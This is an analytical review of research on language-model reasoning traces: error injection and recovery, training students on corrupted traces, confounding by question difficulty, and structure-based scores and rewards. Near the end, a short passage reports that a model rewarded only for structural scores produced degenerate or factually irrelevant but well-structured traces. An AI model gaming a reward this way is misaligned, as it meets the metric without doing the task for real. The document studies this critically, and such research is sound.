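Researchers test directly whether a model relies on its earlier steps by putting an error into a trace and letting the model continue. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the opening of the trace, defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions, and also made the model answer immediately after the opening. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, final-answer accuracy was 40% lower on average when that early answer was wrong.

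This figure is a correlation, and it partly reflects how hard the questions are. The researchers dropped questions that the model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three levels of difficulty, and the gap remained at every level. But an early answer can be wrong because the opening is sound but unfinished, so the 40% does not measure the effect of an error.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took the written solution from a correct response, removed the sentences that announced the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". They made one version with the solution's result intact and another with that single result changed by 1 or 10. For example, a solution with m = 100 and n = 13 gave m + n = 103 instead of 113.

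| Model | Correct result | Altered result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The altered text has the same steps in the same order, with the same dependencies, so only the content changed. The DeepSeek model's score fell by 66 points, even though the error was in a sum that is easy to check. However, the set-up makes the error unusually influential. The researchers' "first step" is a complete solution, so a model that accepts it only has to repeat the result. The word "Alternatively" also prompts the model to try a different method rather than check the sum.

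### How far models recover

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, that pairs 53 competition questions with openings actually written by the 7B DeepSeek model. Each opening led to a wrong early answer, and neither that model nor a 14B version recovered from it. The researchers gave eight open models each question alone and then with the flawed opening as the start of their own trace. For most models, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or about two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost no accuracy, though it solved only 47.2% of the questions.

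These losses are much smaller than those from the altered result, probably because most of the work comes after the opening. Some of the openings may also be barely flawed. In one example, one of the two listed mistakes is only a needlessly abstract way of setting up the problem. Another example does contain a real error, where the model subtracts 2 from a length instead of adding it.

A larger, newer test found better recovery. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their own correct traces. They made one of seven changes, such as inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a passage from Wikipedia, and then let the model continue eight times. They counted a model as recovering if at least five of the eight continuations were right.

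Most models nearly always recovered, though less reliably from early changes. In one comparison, where the change came 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases, an 8B model in 94.0% and a 1.5B model in 65.3%. QwQ-32B also recovered in 97.1% of cases when it took over the 1.5B model's trace, so the ability of the model continuing a trace matters more than the quality of the trace. Recovery usually made the trace longer.

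A paraphrase that kept the trace's meaning but removed many of its expressions of doubt lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. This counts against the view that only the truth of the steps matters.

All nine models had already solved these problems, however, so a model could often redo the damaged work. The wrong steps also came from another model, whose style may have made them easy to notice. Models seem to recover less well from their own errors on hard problems. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took traces in which Qwen3-4B had failed AIME 2026 problems, cut each trace at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the published examples, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. Traces chosen because they failed will inevitably show some decline, but a sharp drop suggests a particular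 wrong turn that the model rarely reversed.

Agents that act through software also have trouble recovering from mistakes. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. This is weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because an agent may have to undo the effects of an action as well as notice the mistake.

Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement about recovery. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct traces from Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. It reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

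Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and sentences on the other two tests, so they also tried the reverse. Altered sentences led to wrong answers in 6.5% of GSM8K cases, and altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of alteration. On GSM8K, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error, as if it had not needed the step. The iGSM results fit this pattern, since the model with no trace solved nearly all the short problems and few of the long ones.

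The altered step may not have caused some of the failures on hard tasks. Two human readers checked a sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases that a simple rule had classed as following the error, and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. A 7B DeepSeek model distilled from R1 followed errors less often than Gemma did, with a smaller difference between easy and hard tasks.

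## Whether the training experiments separate structure from content

The slogan "structure, not content" rests mainly on Li and colleagues' finding that a student model learned more from traces with most of their digits randomised than from traces with most of their steps out of order. This comparison supports the slogan only if both changes damage the traces by similar amounts, randomising the digits preserves the structure, and reordering the steps preserves the content.

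### Unequal doses

Overwriting 70% of the digits alters much less text than shuffling 67% of the steps, although the percentages are similar. The steps in this experiment are long passages, so shuffling 67% of them moves roughly two-thirds of the text, while overwriting digits leaves every word in place.

Overwriting digits is a much larger change than shuffling steps, judged by how many statements stay true. When 70% of the digits are overwritten, each digit has only a 37% chance of keeping its value. The equation 21 × 16 = 14 from the manatee example has six digits, and all six would survive in only about one in 400 traces (0.37⁶ ≈ 0.0026). A shuffle may move the equation but leaves it unchanged.

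We could also match the amounts of digit corruption and shuffling by their effect. Overwriting 70% of the digits and shuffling a third of the steps each led the student to solve 18 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500. By that measure, the fair comparison for shuffling 67% of the steps is overwriting more than 70% of the digits. Li and colleagues tried only one higher percentage, 100%, which lowered the average score from 62.0% to 2.7%.

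A student that did not depend on content would not collapse like that. The correct digit remains the most common one at every dose below 100%, and even at 90% it appears 19% of the time, against 9% for each wrong digit. A student that always writes the likeliest digit should stay accurate until very close to 100%, whereas the accuracy of one that copies the proportions in its training data should fall much sooner. Runs at 80%, 90% and 95% would distinguish the two. In either case, good scores at 70% show that a student can recover the right numbers from noisy ones, but not that it can do without the right numbers.

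Errors that do not cancel out in this way had a steadier effect. As Chandra and colleagues raised the share of deliberately flawed traces in their training mixtures from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 18% to 14%, 12% and 8%. One flawed trace tries to work out how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. It computes lemons per gallon and then scales to 4 gallons, as a good solution would, but it also multiplies by the square root of 24 and divides by the cube root of 4 for no valid reason, and it ends with 9.26 lemons instead of 3. If the other flawed traces are like this one, the experiment damaged content, left most of the structure intact, and made the model worse than it was before training.

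### Thirty problems

Chance is a second difficulty. Li and colleagues' student models all have AIME 2024 scores that are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered each of the 30 problems once. If so, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the standard error for a model that solves 40% of them is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 percentage points.

The table gives the losses on each benchmark relative to the student trained on intact traces.

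| Change to the traces | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AMC 2023 (40 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 3 problems | 0 | 3 | 2.4 points |
| 70% of digits overwritten | 3 | 0 | 18 | 3.7 points |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 4 | 2 | 36 | 10.9 points |
| 67% of steps deleted | 4 | 9 | 25 | 10.4 points |
| 67% of steps replaced | 6 | 7 | 37 | 12.5 points |

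The preprint's abstract does not mention AIME in connection with these changes, but the introduction uses it to illustrate both halves of the claim. It reports that randomising half the digits lowered the score by 3.3 points, which is one problem, and that shuffling 67% of the steps lowered it by 13.3 points, which is four problems. Randomising 70% of the digits, a more comparable change, lost three problems.

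Because all the students took the same test, comparing them problem by problem would be more sensitive than the standard error implies. But the AIME difference could still plausibly be due to chance. Suppose the student trained on shuffled steps failed four problems that the student trained on intact traces solved, and solved none that the other failed. If the two students were equally good, a four-to-none split in either direction would happen one time in eight.

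The average score weights the four benchmarks equally, so one AIME problem counts as much as 17 MATH500 problems, and AIME accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers. AIME and AMC alone give the average a standard error of about 2.8 points, or about 4 points for the difference between two students if we treat their results as independent. The losses from training on wrong answers (3.2 points) and from overwriting 70% of the digits (4.3 points) are therefore hard to distinguish from either no loss or losses twice as large, so the data do not establish that content has "minimal impact".

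Results on the larger benchmarks support the direction of the claim. On MATH500, training on traces with 67% of the steps shuffled reduced the number of problems solved by twice as much as training on traces with 70% of the digits overwritten. The difference was 18 problems, or 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points if the results are independent and probably less if we compare them problem by problem. On OlympiadBench the difference was 7.2 points, and the student trained on shuffled steps scored 47.6%, the same as before training. At these levels of corruption, shuffled steps probably did more harm than random digits.

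These standard errors still leave out some of the variation. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points and varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Their models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so a 32-billion-parameter student's scores may vary less.

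Li and colleagues trained each student once, and repeating the test does not average out chance variation in training. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B three times on corrected versions of its own failed solutions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard error of the mean was about a tenth of the mean, which implies that single runs typically differed from the mean by about a sixth of its value. The task was different, with problems chosen because the model always failed them, so this result shows that training variation can be large but does not estimate its size for Li and colleagues' students.

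### Changes that affect both

Even with exact measurements, the three changes to the steps would not isolate structure. Li and colleagues print a trace that counts the integers n for which √((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)) is a real number. Its steps show that n = 1 and every n from 100 to 999 qualify, then add 1 and 900 to get 901. If a shuffle puts the counting step first, its wording stays the same, but it now relies on ranges and numbers that no earlier step has derived, and a student trained on the shuffled trace learns to write numbers it has not derived.

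This may be the same fault that Lee and colleagues found in traces written to reach a known answer, where a single unsupported line caused most of the harm. They attributed the harm to content, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the same kind of harm would count as evidence for structure.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tests a milder change of order. It aims to make published traces readable for people but hard for rival developers to use for training. It argues that shuffling, deleting and inserting steps make a trace very hard for people to follow. In its method, GPT-4o summarises each intermediate conclusion and puts the summary before the supporting reasoning. Every statement stays true and relevant, and readers can find the justification for each conclusion just below it. Because the rewriting also changes the wording, a fair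 control would be a trace that GPT-4o has rewritten in the original order.

Replacing steps alters content even more directly than shuffling them does. A combinatorics passage in a geometry solution breaks the sequence, but it also contains the wrong facts, quantities and operations for the problem. Replacement did the most harm of the three changes, and the experiment does not show how much of that harm came from the broken sequence. The swapped traces of Puduppully and colleagues keep the sequence coherent and change only the problem, and they also failed on long arithmetic problems.

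Deleting steps removes results that later steps use, and it also teaches the student to write less. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student averaged 6,798 tokens per AIME response, about half as many as the student trained on intact traces. Length probably doesn't fully explain its AIME score of 26.7%, because the student trained on traces with 67% of the steps shuffled got the same score while averaging 16,221 tokens.

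The changes to content have the opposite problem, since some of them may barely touch it. A trace with a wrong final answer can be correct almost throughout. Chandra and colleagues describe a set of traces as a mixture,

P(y | x) = λ P_c(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_e(y | x)

where λ is the share of correct steps, and P_c and P_e are the distributions of correct and erroneous steps for problem x. Sorting traces by final answer is a poor way of changing λ. For the course-selection problem described earlier, the trace with the right answer counts the same selections several times. Another trace splits the problem properly into programmes with both mathematics courses, only algebra and only geometry. It then takes the number of ways to choose two courses from three to be 6 instead of 3, and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 9. Here the trace with the wrong answer has the better structure and most of the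 right content.

The same ambiguity affects a result from Yu and colleagues, who added wrong traces to small sets of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when they added five wrong traces for every correct one. They suggest that wrong traces reinforce patterns of reasoning. But the wrong traces also contained thousands of correct calculations, and a model with only 512 correct examples could benefit from both the patterns and the calculations.

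Removing the "wait" sentences is the hardest change to classify. Li and colleagues count it as a change to content, but a sentence such as "Wait, but n = 100 is included in 100 < n < 1000?" starts a check, and researchers who divide traces into sentences would treat it as a separate step. By their definition, deleting all such sentences changes the structure. Since the deletion lowered the score by only 3.3 points, the experiment would then be evidence that a student can do without some of the structure.

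The structural versions all kept the orderly, correct written solution at the end of the response, whereas the digit versions apparently had digits overwritten there too. This difference should have helped the students trained on disordered steps, which would work against Li and colleagues' conclusion, but those students still did worse.

### Closeness to the student's own writing

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra and colleagues propose that a student learns best from text close to what it would write itself, an explanation that depends on neither structure nor correctness. To test this, they had a teacher model, Gemma-2-27B, attempt each training problem 64 times, then randomly picked one response with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. They trained students on the right responses, the wrong responses, human solutions, or the teacher's paraphrases of the human solutions. The table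 gives the best accuracy each student reached during training, measured on MATH500 and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Test | Student | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model, wrong | Model, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 37% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% | 43% | 49% |
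| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% | 45% | 47% |

Training on model-written traces beat training on human solutions in every row of the table, whether the traces' answers were right or wrong. The advantage was larger on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% after training on human solutions, 58% after training on right traces and 59% after training on wrong ones. Correctness still mattered in the table, where right traces beat wrong ones in all five rows, by 2 to 6 points, although the same teacher wrote both. Chandra and colleagues accept that correctness helps when the traces are equally close to the student.

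They measure closeness by the student's loss at the start of training, which is the average of −log p over the tokens. With Gemma-2-2B as the student, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on the teacher's correct traces. This means the student gave a typical token a probability of about 42% in the human solutions and 57% in the teacher's traces.

Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the human solutions (the exponential of their average loss) from 3.996 to 3.873. The loss therefore fell by 0.03, only about a tenth of the gap between human and model-written traces. (The two measurements must differ in some way, since a perplexity of 3.996 corresponds to a loss of 1.39, not 0.86.) Yet the paraphrased solutions improved Gemma-2-2B half as much as the teacher's own correct traces did, and they improved Gemma-2-9B more than those traces did. Either small changes in closeness have large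 effects, or paraphrasing improved something else.

The answer format is one possible explanation. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase announces its final answer in the wording the prompt requests, but the human solution does not. If this is typical, the student models trained on paraphrases also had more practice in presenting an answer as instructed.

Some of the gains on MATH500 are also unreliable. Choosing the best score during training favours the student whose scores fluctuate most. Llama-3.1-8B peaked higher with wrong traces (23%) than with human solutions (19%), but its average was lower (15% against 17%). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH500, did no better with model-written traces than with human solutions. The gains on GSM8K and Qwen's 17-point gain on MBPP are too large to dismiss as fluctuation.

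Gemma-2-2B learned less from its own traces than from a larger model's, which suggests that closeness to the student's own output is not all that matters. It scored 19% on MATH500 after training on its own right traces and 15% after training on its own wrong ones, each four points lower than with the larger model's traces of the same kind. A shortage of examples may explain the gap for right traces, because the student had solved only 1,295 of the training problems, but it had no such shortage of wrong traces.

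Deshmukh and colleagues varied closeness with correctness held fixed. They took GSM8K problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 16 times out of 16, and had another model correct the student's failed attempts. One set of corrections changed as little as possible, and two others rewrote more of the text. A program confirmed all the answers. They measured the distance from the student's own writing as

Λ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

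where π is the student's probability for a text, y⁺ is the correction and y⁻ is the failed attempt. The median Λ went from −86 for the smallest edits to −433 for the largest. Students trained on the two larger rewrites solved only 54% and 45% as many of the hard problems as the student trained on minimal edits.

The reference solutions from GSM8K, which keep nothing of the student's attempt, did not fit the pattern. Training on them was 87% as effective as training on minimal edits for the hard problems, though it reduced the student's accuracy on other GSM8K problems the most. Besides being closer to the student's attempt, minimal edits identify the mistake precisely, because the training rewards the corrected words and penalises the words they replace. They also keep most of the student's own structure, which a larger rewrite may not.

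The traces' closeness to the student's own writing could explain why students learn nearly as well from wrong traces as from right ones, because both come from the same teacher. It explains much less about the effect of shuffling steps. Most words in a shuffled step are as predictable as before, and the unpredictable ones come mainly where two steps meet or where a step refers to something that no longer comes before it. Random digits are almost always hard to predict. If the traces contain enough digits, the versions with random digits may have been further from the student's own writing than the shuffled ones, and closeness would wrongly predict that random digits do more harm than shuffling. Li and colleagues did not report the student's starting loss on their altered traces, so this is untested.

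### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would damage content alone, structure alone, and both, using changes that each affect only one of the two. Artificial problems such as iGSM make this possible, because a program can track every quantity and dependency. The table shows four versions of the manatee trace. The wrong version starts from 17 ilea instead of 18 and calculates correctly from there.

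| | Numbers right | First number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | w = 18, A = 21, Q = 21, m = 16, z = 14 | w = 17, A = 20, Q = 20, m = 14, z = 4 |
| m moved before Q | w = 18, A = 21, m = 16, Q = 21, z = 14 | w = 17, A = 20, m = 14, Q = 20, z = 4 |

Carrying an error through the later steps keeps them consistent with it, whereas inserting random digits does not. Training on wrong final answers harms a student model by itself, so the answer needs to be varied separately from the steps. Half of the versions with wrong numbers could end with the true answer, although their last line would then contradict the steps before it.

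Let a be the students' accuracy after training on intact traces, b their accuracy when the traces have wrong numbers, c when the steps are in the wrong order, and d when the traces have both errors. Wrong numbers lower accuracy by a − b when the steps are in order and by c − d when they are not. If students learn structure and ignore content, both differences should be small and a − c should be large. If disorder does its harm by making the numbers unreliable, wrong numbers should do less additional harm in a disordered trace, so c − d should be smaller than a − b. Both kinds of corruption would have to be moderate, because if one alone removed everything a student could learn from the traces, adding the other could not lower accuracy further.

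Researchers could match damage to structure with damage to content by the number of tokens changed, the rise in the student's starting loss, or the fall in accuracy when a finished model has to continue from the damaged trace, but none of these measures is neutral. The safest course is to test several amounts of each kind of damage and compare the curves under all three measures. If disorder does more harm under every measure, the claim about structure is sound. If the ranking depends on the measure, there is no general answer to which matters more. Recording the starting loss would also test the rival explanation, which predicts that accuracy depends on how close the traces are to the student's own output, whatever the type of damage.

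The test sets would have to be much larger than AIME. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two students at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

problems, where p is their typical accuracy. For a difference of 3 points at 60% accuracy, n is about 4,200, close to the 4,096 that Puduppully and colleagues used. With 30 problems, the smallest difference that the same test could reliably detect is 35 points. Comparing the students problem by problem would reduce these numbers, but each version would still need several training runs.

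The experiment would also need several student models. Li and colleagues trained a range of models on intact traces but only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered ones, and that model already solved 85% of MATH500. A student that knows less mathematics has more to learn from the content of a trace, so the design should include weak students as well as strong ones, and ordinary mathematics problems as well as artificial ones. Combining four levels of each kind of damage, including no damage, gives 16 versions of the training set. Training three students five times on each version would take 240 runs. Li and colleagues needed 20 hours on eight H100 processors for one full fine-tuning run, so most of the students would have to be much smaller than theirs.

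## Whether good structure causes right answers or only accompanies them

The training experiments don't show whether an already trained model would give better answers if it organised its own traces better. Graph classifiers can tell right traces from wrong ones more often than chance, but this may be due to the difficulty of the questions. On hard questions, a model tries several approaches, abandons some and revisits its results, and it also tends to get the answer wrong.

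### A correlation that vanishes within each question

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for an easy question and 100 for a hard one, and we call a trace tangled if the model abandons at least one approach in it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Tidy traces | Right answers | Tangled traces | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard question | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
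| Both questions | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

Tidy and tangled traces do equally well on each question, so tidying them would not improve the results. Tidy traces look 36 points better only when the two questions are pooled.

Some striking results come from pooling questions in this way. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems and looked for bursts, in which the model backtracks repeatedly within a few hundred words. On AIME 2024, wrong traces averaged 4.8 bursts and right ones 1.9. Wrong traces also contained more backtracking at the same relative position, so their greater length doesn't fully explain the difference. Problem difficulty still could, because most of the wrong traces come from hard problems.

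Their filter has the same problem. Discarding the traces with the worst bursts raised the accuracy of the remaining AIME 2024 traces from 73.2% to 77.8%, but a filter can raise accuracy just by discarding traces from hard problems. Discarding every response over 10,000 words raised accuracy to 82.9% and kept more of the traces.

Some differences between right and wrong traces disappear when researchers control for the question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces while holding question, model and length constant. The density of self-corrections did not differ significantly on either of two problem sets (p = 0.15 and 0.16), but hedging phrases were still more common in wrong traces on one of them.

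### The failed-step fraction

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made all their main comparisons between traces answering the same question. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1, two models distilled from R1, three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models. The questions were 300 competition problems from HARP and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

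They measured the length of each trace and the share of its text that reviews earlier work by checking, restating or undoing it. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps that belong to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is

FSF = failed steps / all steps

A step counts as failed if it belongs to an approach that the model abandoned, whether or not the step is true. If five of a trace's 20 steps are in such an approach, its fraction of failed steps is 0.25. If the manatee trace ended with 21 × 16 = 15, its fraction would still be 0, the best possible value, because the model never abandoned an approach.

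To remove the effect of difficulty, Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average from the values for its traces and correlated what was left:

r = corr(m − m̄, c − c̄)

Here m is the trace's length, review share or failed-step fraction, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. m̄ and c̄ are their averages for that question. In the invented example, this correlation is exactly zero. A logistic regression with a separate baseline for each question gave similar results.

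For all ten models and on both sets of questions, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more likely to reach the right answer. For most models, so were shorter traces and traces with less review, but Claude did better on mathematics when it reviewed more, and some DeepSeek models did better on easier problems when their traces were longer. The correlations were most consistent on the three hardest levels of HARP. Other graph measures correlated more weakly with right answers, and the position of the first failure in the graph had almost no correlation with them.

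The difficulty of the question therefore cannot explain the result, but attempts at the same question differ in other ways. A poor first idea can lead to both abandoned branches and a wrong answer. The abandoned branches may also be an effect of failure, since a model that hasn't found a convincing answer will keep trying new approaches. Sampling temperature could also contribute. Feng and colleagues drew traces at four temperatures, and a higher temperature makes word choice more random, which might increase both abandoned branches and errors. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because they sampled Claude at only one temperature and found the same pattern.

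### Choosing traces with fewer failed steps

Feng and colleagues next sampled 64 traces per question and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice and helped every model on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review generally helped less.

They call this causal evidence because they intervened on the rule for choosing a trace, but choosing a trace does not change it. The rule would work just as well if abandoned branches accompanied wrong answers to a given question without causing them. The experiment therefore confirms only that the fraction predicts which attempt is right. It also leaves out majority voting, which did much better than choosing a single trace in earlier tests by Jiang and colleagues.

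In a repeat on HARP, Qwen's accuracy fell to 0 under the rules that chose the shortest trace or the trace with the least review. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on these problems, but it is unclear why familiarity would make the shortest trace wrong every time. Broken or unfinished traces could also produce this result.

### Removing failed branches

Feng and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the traces themselves. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and located the first and last failed branch in each. They had the model continue eight times from just after the branch, eight from just before it, and eight with a short summary in place of the branch.

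| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The paper concludes that a failed branch biases later reasoning even after the model has abandoned it.

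Part of this gain would appear even if failed branches were harmless, because all the traces had ended in wrong answers. Removing the branch lets the model try again from an earlier point. Such traces are more likely to contain poor continuations from that point, so a new attempt would do better on average.

For example, suppose half of the continuations from some point have a 60% chance of success and half have a 20% chance, for an average of 40%. Two-thirds of the traces that end wrong will have followed the worse path, so their average chance of success afterwards is only 33%. Going back to the earlier point would gain about 7 points, whatever text the model had written in between. A fair control would remove successful stretches of similar length from the same traces, and failed branches from traces that ended right.

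Summarizing failed branches helps to separate structure from content, because a summary greatly reduces the number of failed steps while keeping the idea. For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing preserved most of the gain from removing the branches. For the first branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces, it preserved only 1.5 of 8.4 points. Mentioning the failed idea there did almost as much harm as writing it out, which is evidence against the number of failed steps as the cause.

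Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that the content of an earlier attempt matters a great deal. They put a wrong solution in the prompt, asked the model to check it and then had it write a new one. On 132 questions from GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 35.7%. Most of the models they tested still did worse when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so seeing an earlier attempt is not harmful in itself. The strongest models were more resistant. GPT-5 scored 88.8% on ten AIME 2024 problems without a wrong draft and 88.1% with one.

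Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so a program can measure how far apart two solutions are. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, so the wrong content influenced the structure of the next attempt. If this also happens within a trace, structure could predict errors that content caused.

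### Scoring the role of each sentence

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, measure structure by the role that each sentence plays in an argument. (Their method is separate from *TRACES*, the study by Belkhiter and colleagues.) A small language model gives each sentence any of eight labels. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument:

- claim, a conclusion
- evidence, a fact or given information
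- warrant, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim
- backing, such as a theorem that supports a warrant
- qualifier, an expression of certainty or doubt
- rebuttal, an objection or exception

The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking. For example, "Wait, I should check that product" is monitoring, and "That result is right" is evaluation.

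The score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. For each combination, the number of shared labels is divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. The highest result is the sentence's score, and state validity is the average score over all sentences. A plain claim gets 1, a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5, and monitoring alone gets 0.

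Transition coherence depends on the order of the labels:

transition coherence = ½ × [(good − bad) / all + 1]

The method counts moves from one labelled sentence to the next. A move from warrant to claim is rated good, a move from monitoring to more monitoring is rated bad, and many others are neutral. In one example, gpt-oss-20b's trace goes back and forth between psychiatric diagnoses before giving the right one. Its state validity is 0.37 and its transition coherence is 0.52, so its score is 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.42. A confident argument from a false premise can score much higher.

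Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.741 between the score and accuracy, calculated from 273 pairs of averages, one for each of seven models on each of 39 benchmarks. Models write more orderly arguments on benchmarks where they do well, but differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern. The correlations for individual models, 0.78 to 0.91, also come from comparing easy benchmarks with hard ones. On a single benchmark, a model with a higher score can be less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% of AIME 2025 with an average score of 0.556, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 27% with 0.573.

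The 0.741 may also be too high because Kim and Yang tried many combinations of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They don't report a test on separate data.

One of their tests does hold the question fixed, by comparing responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to the same prompts. They predicted that GPT-4.1, acting as judge, would prefer the response with the higher structural score, and this was right for 64.4% of the mathematics prompts. Predicting that it would prefer the longer response was right for only 36.8%, so always predicting the shorter one would have been right for about 63.2%. The percentages fit a total of 87 prompts, in which case the structural score was right on one more prompt than always predicting the shorter response.

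### A training reward for structure

Kim and Yang also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K with

reward = 2 × correctness + TRACE + length

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the length term rises towards 1 as the trace gets longer. Another copy was trained without the TRACE term, and both copies were tested on GSM8K and on science questions from ARC-Challenge.

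| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correctness and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The difference on GSM8K is about 90 of its 1,319 test problems, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. However, Kim and Yang give only one result per reward, and training runs can vary. If repeated runs show the same difference, then adding the structural reward caused the improvement, because nothing else about the training differed.

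Better structure may not have caused the right answers. Training changes the whole model, so its calculations may have improved along with the roles of its sentences. The comparison may also have favoured TRACE. For each problem, the model makes four attempts, and training favours those with above-average rewards. When all four are right, the correctness terms cancel, so without TRACE only length separates the attempts, and training favours longer text. The TRACE term may have helped partly by weakening this preference for length. Training with correctness alone would test this, as would a run that assigned the TRACE scores to the attempts at random.

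Without a reward for correctness, a model rewarded only for its TRACE score produced traces that shrank to a single claim and a little evidence. When length was rewarded too, the model wrote well-structured but factually irrelevant arguments. A model can therefore learn the structure that TRACE rewards without learning to reason correctly.

### Resampling from a single sentence

Bogdan and colleagues avoid the problem of difficulty in another way. Their continuations with a given sentence and with a replacement share the question and all the earlier text. The importance of a sentence S is

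importance = D_KL[p(answer | replacement) ‖ p(answer | S)]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the right answer appears in 40% of continuations with a replacement and 90% with S, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

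Their main finding, that sentences which plan or express doubt matter more than calculations, rests on 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four to get 20. This is one too many because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a right answer declines until sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal, and then rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model later identifies the discrepancy between its two results and works out the cause.

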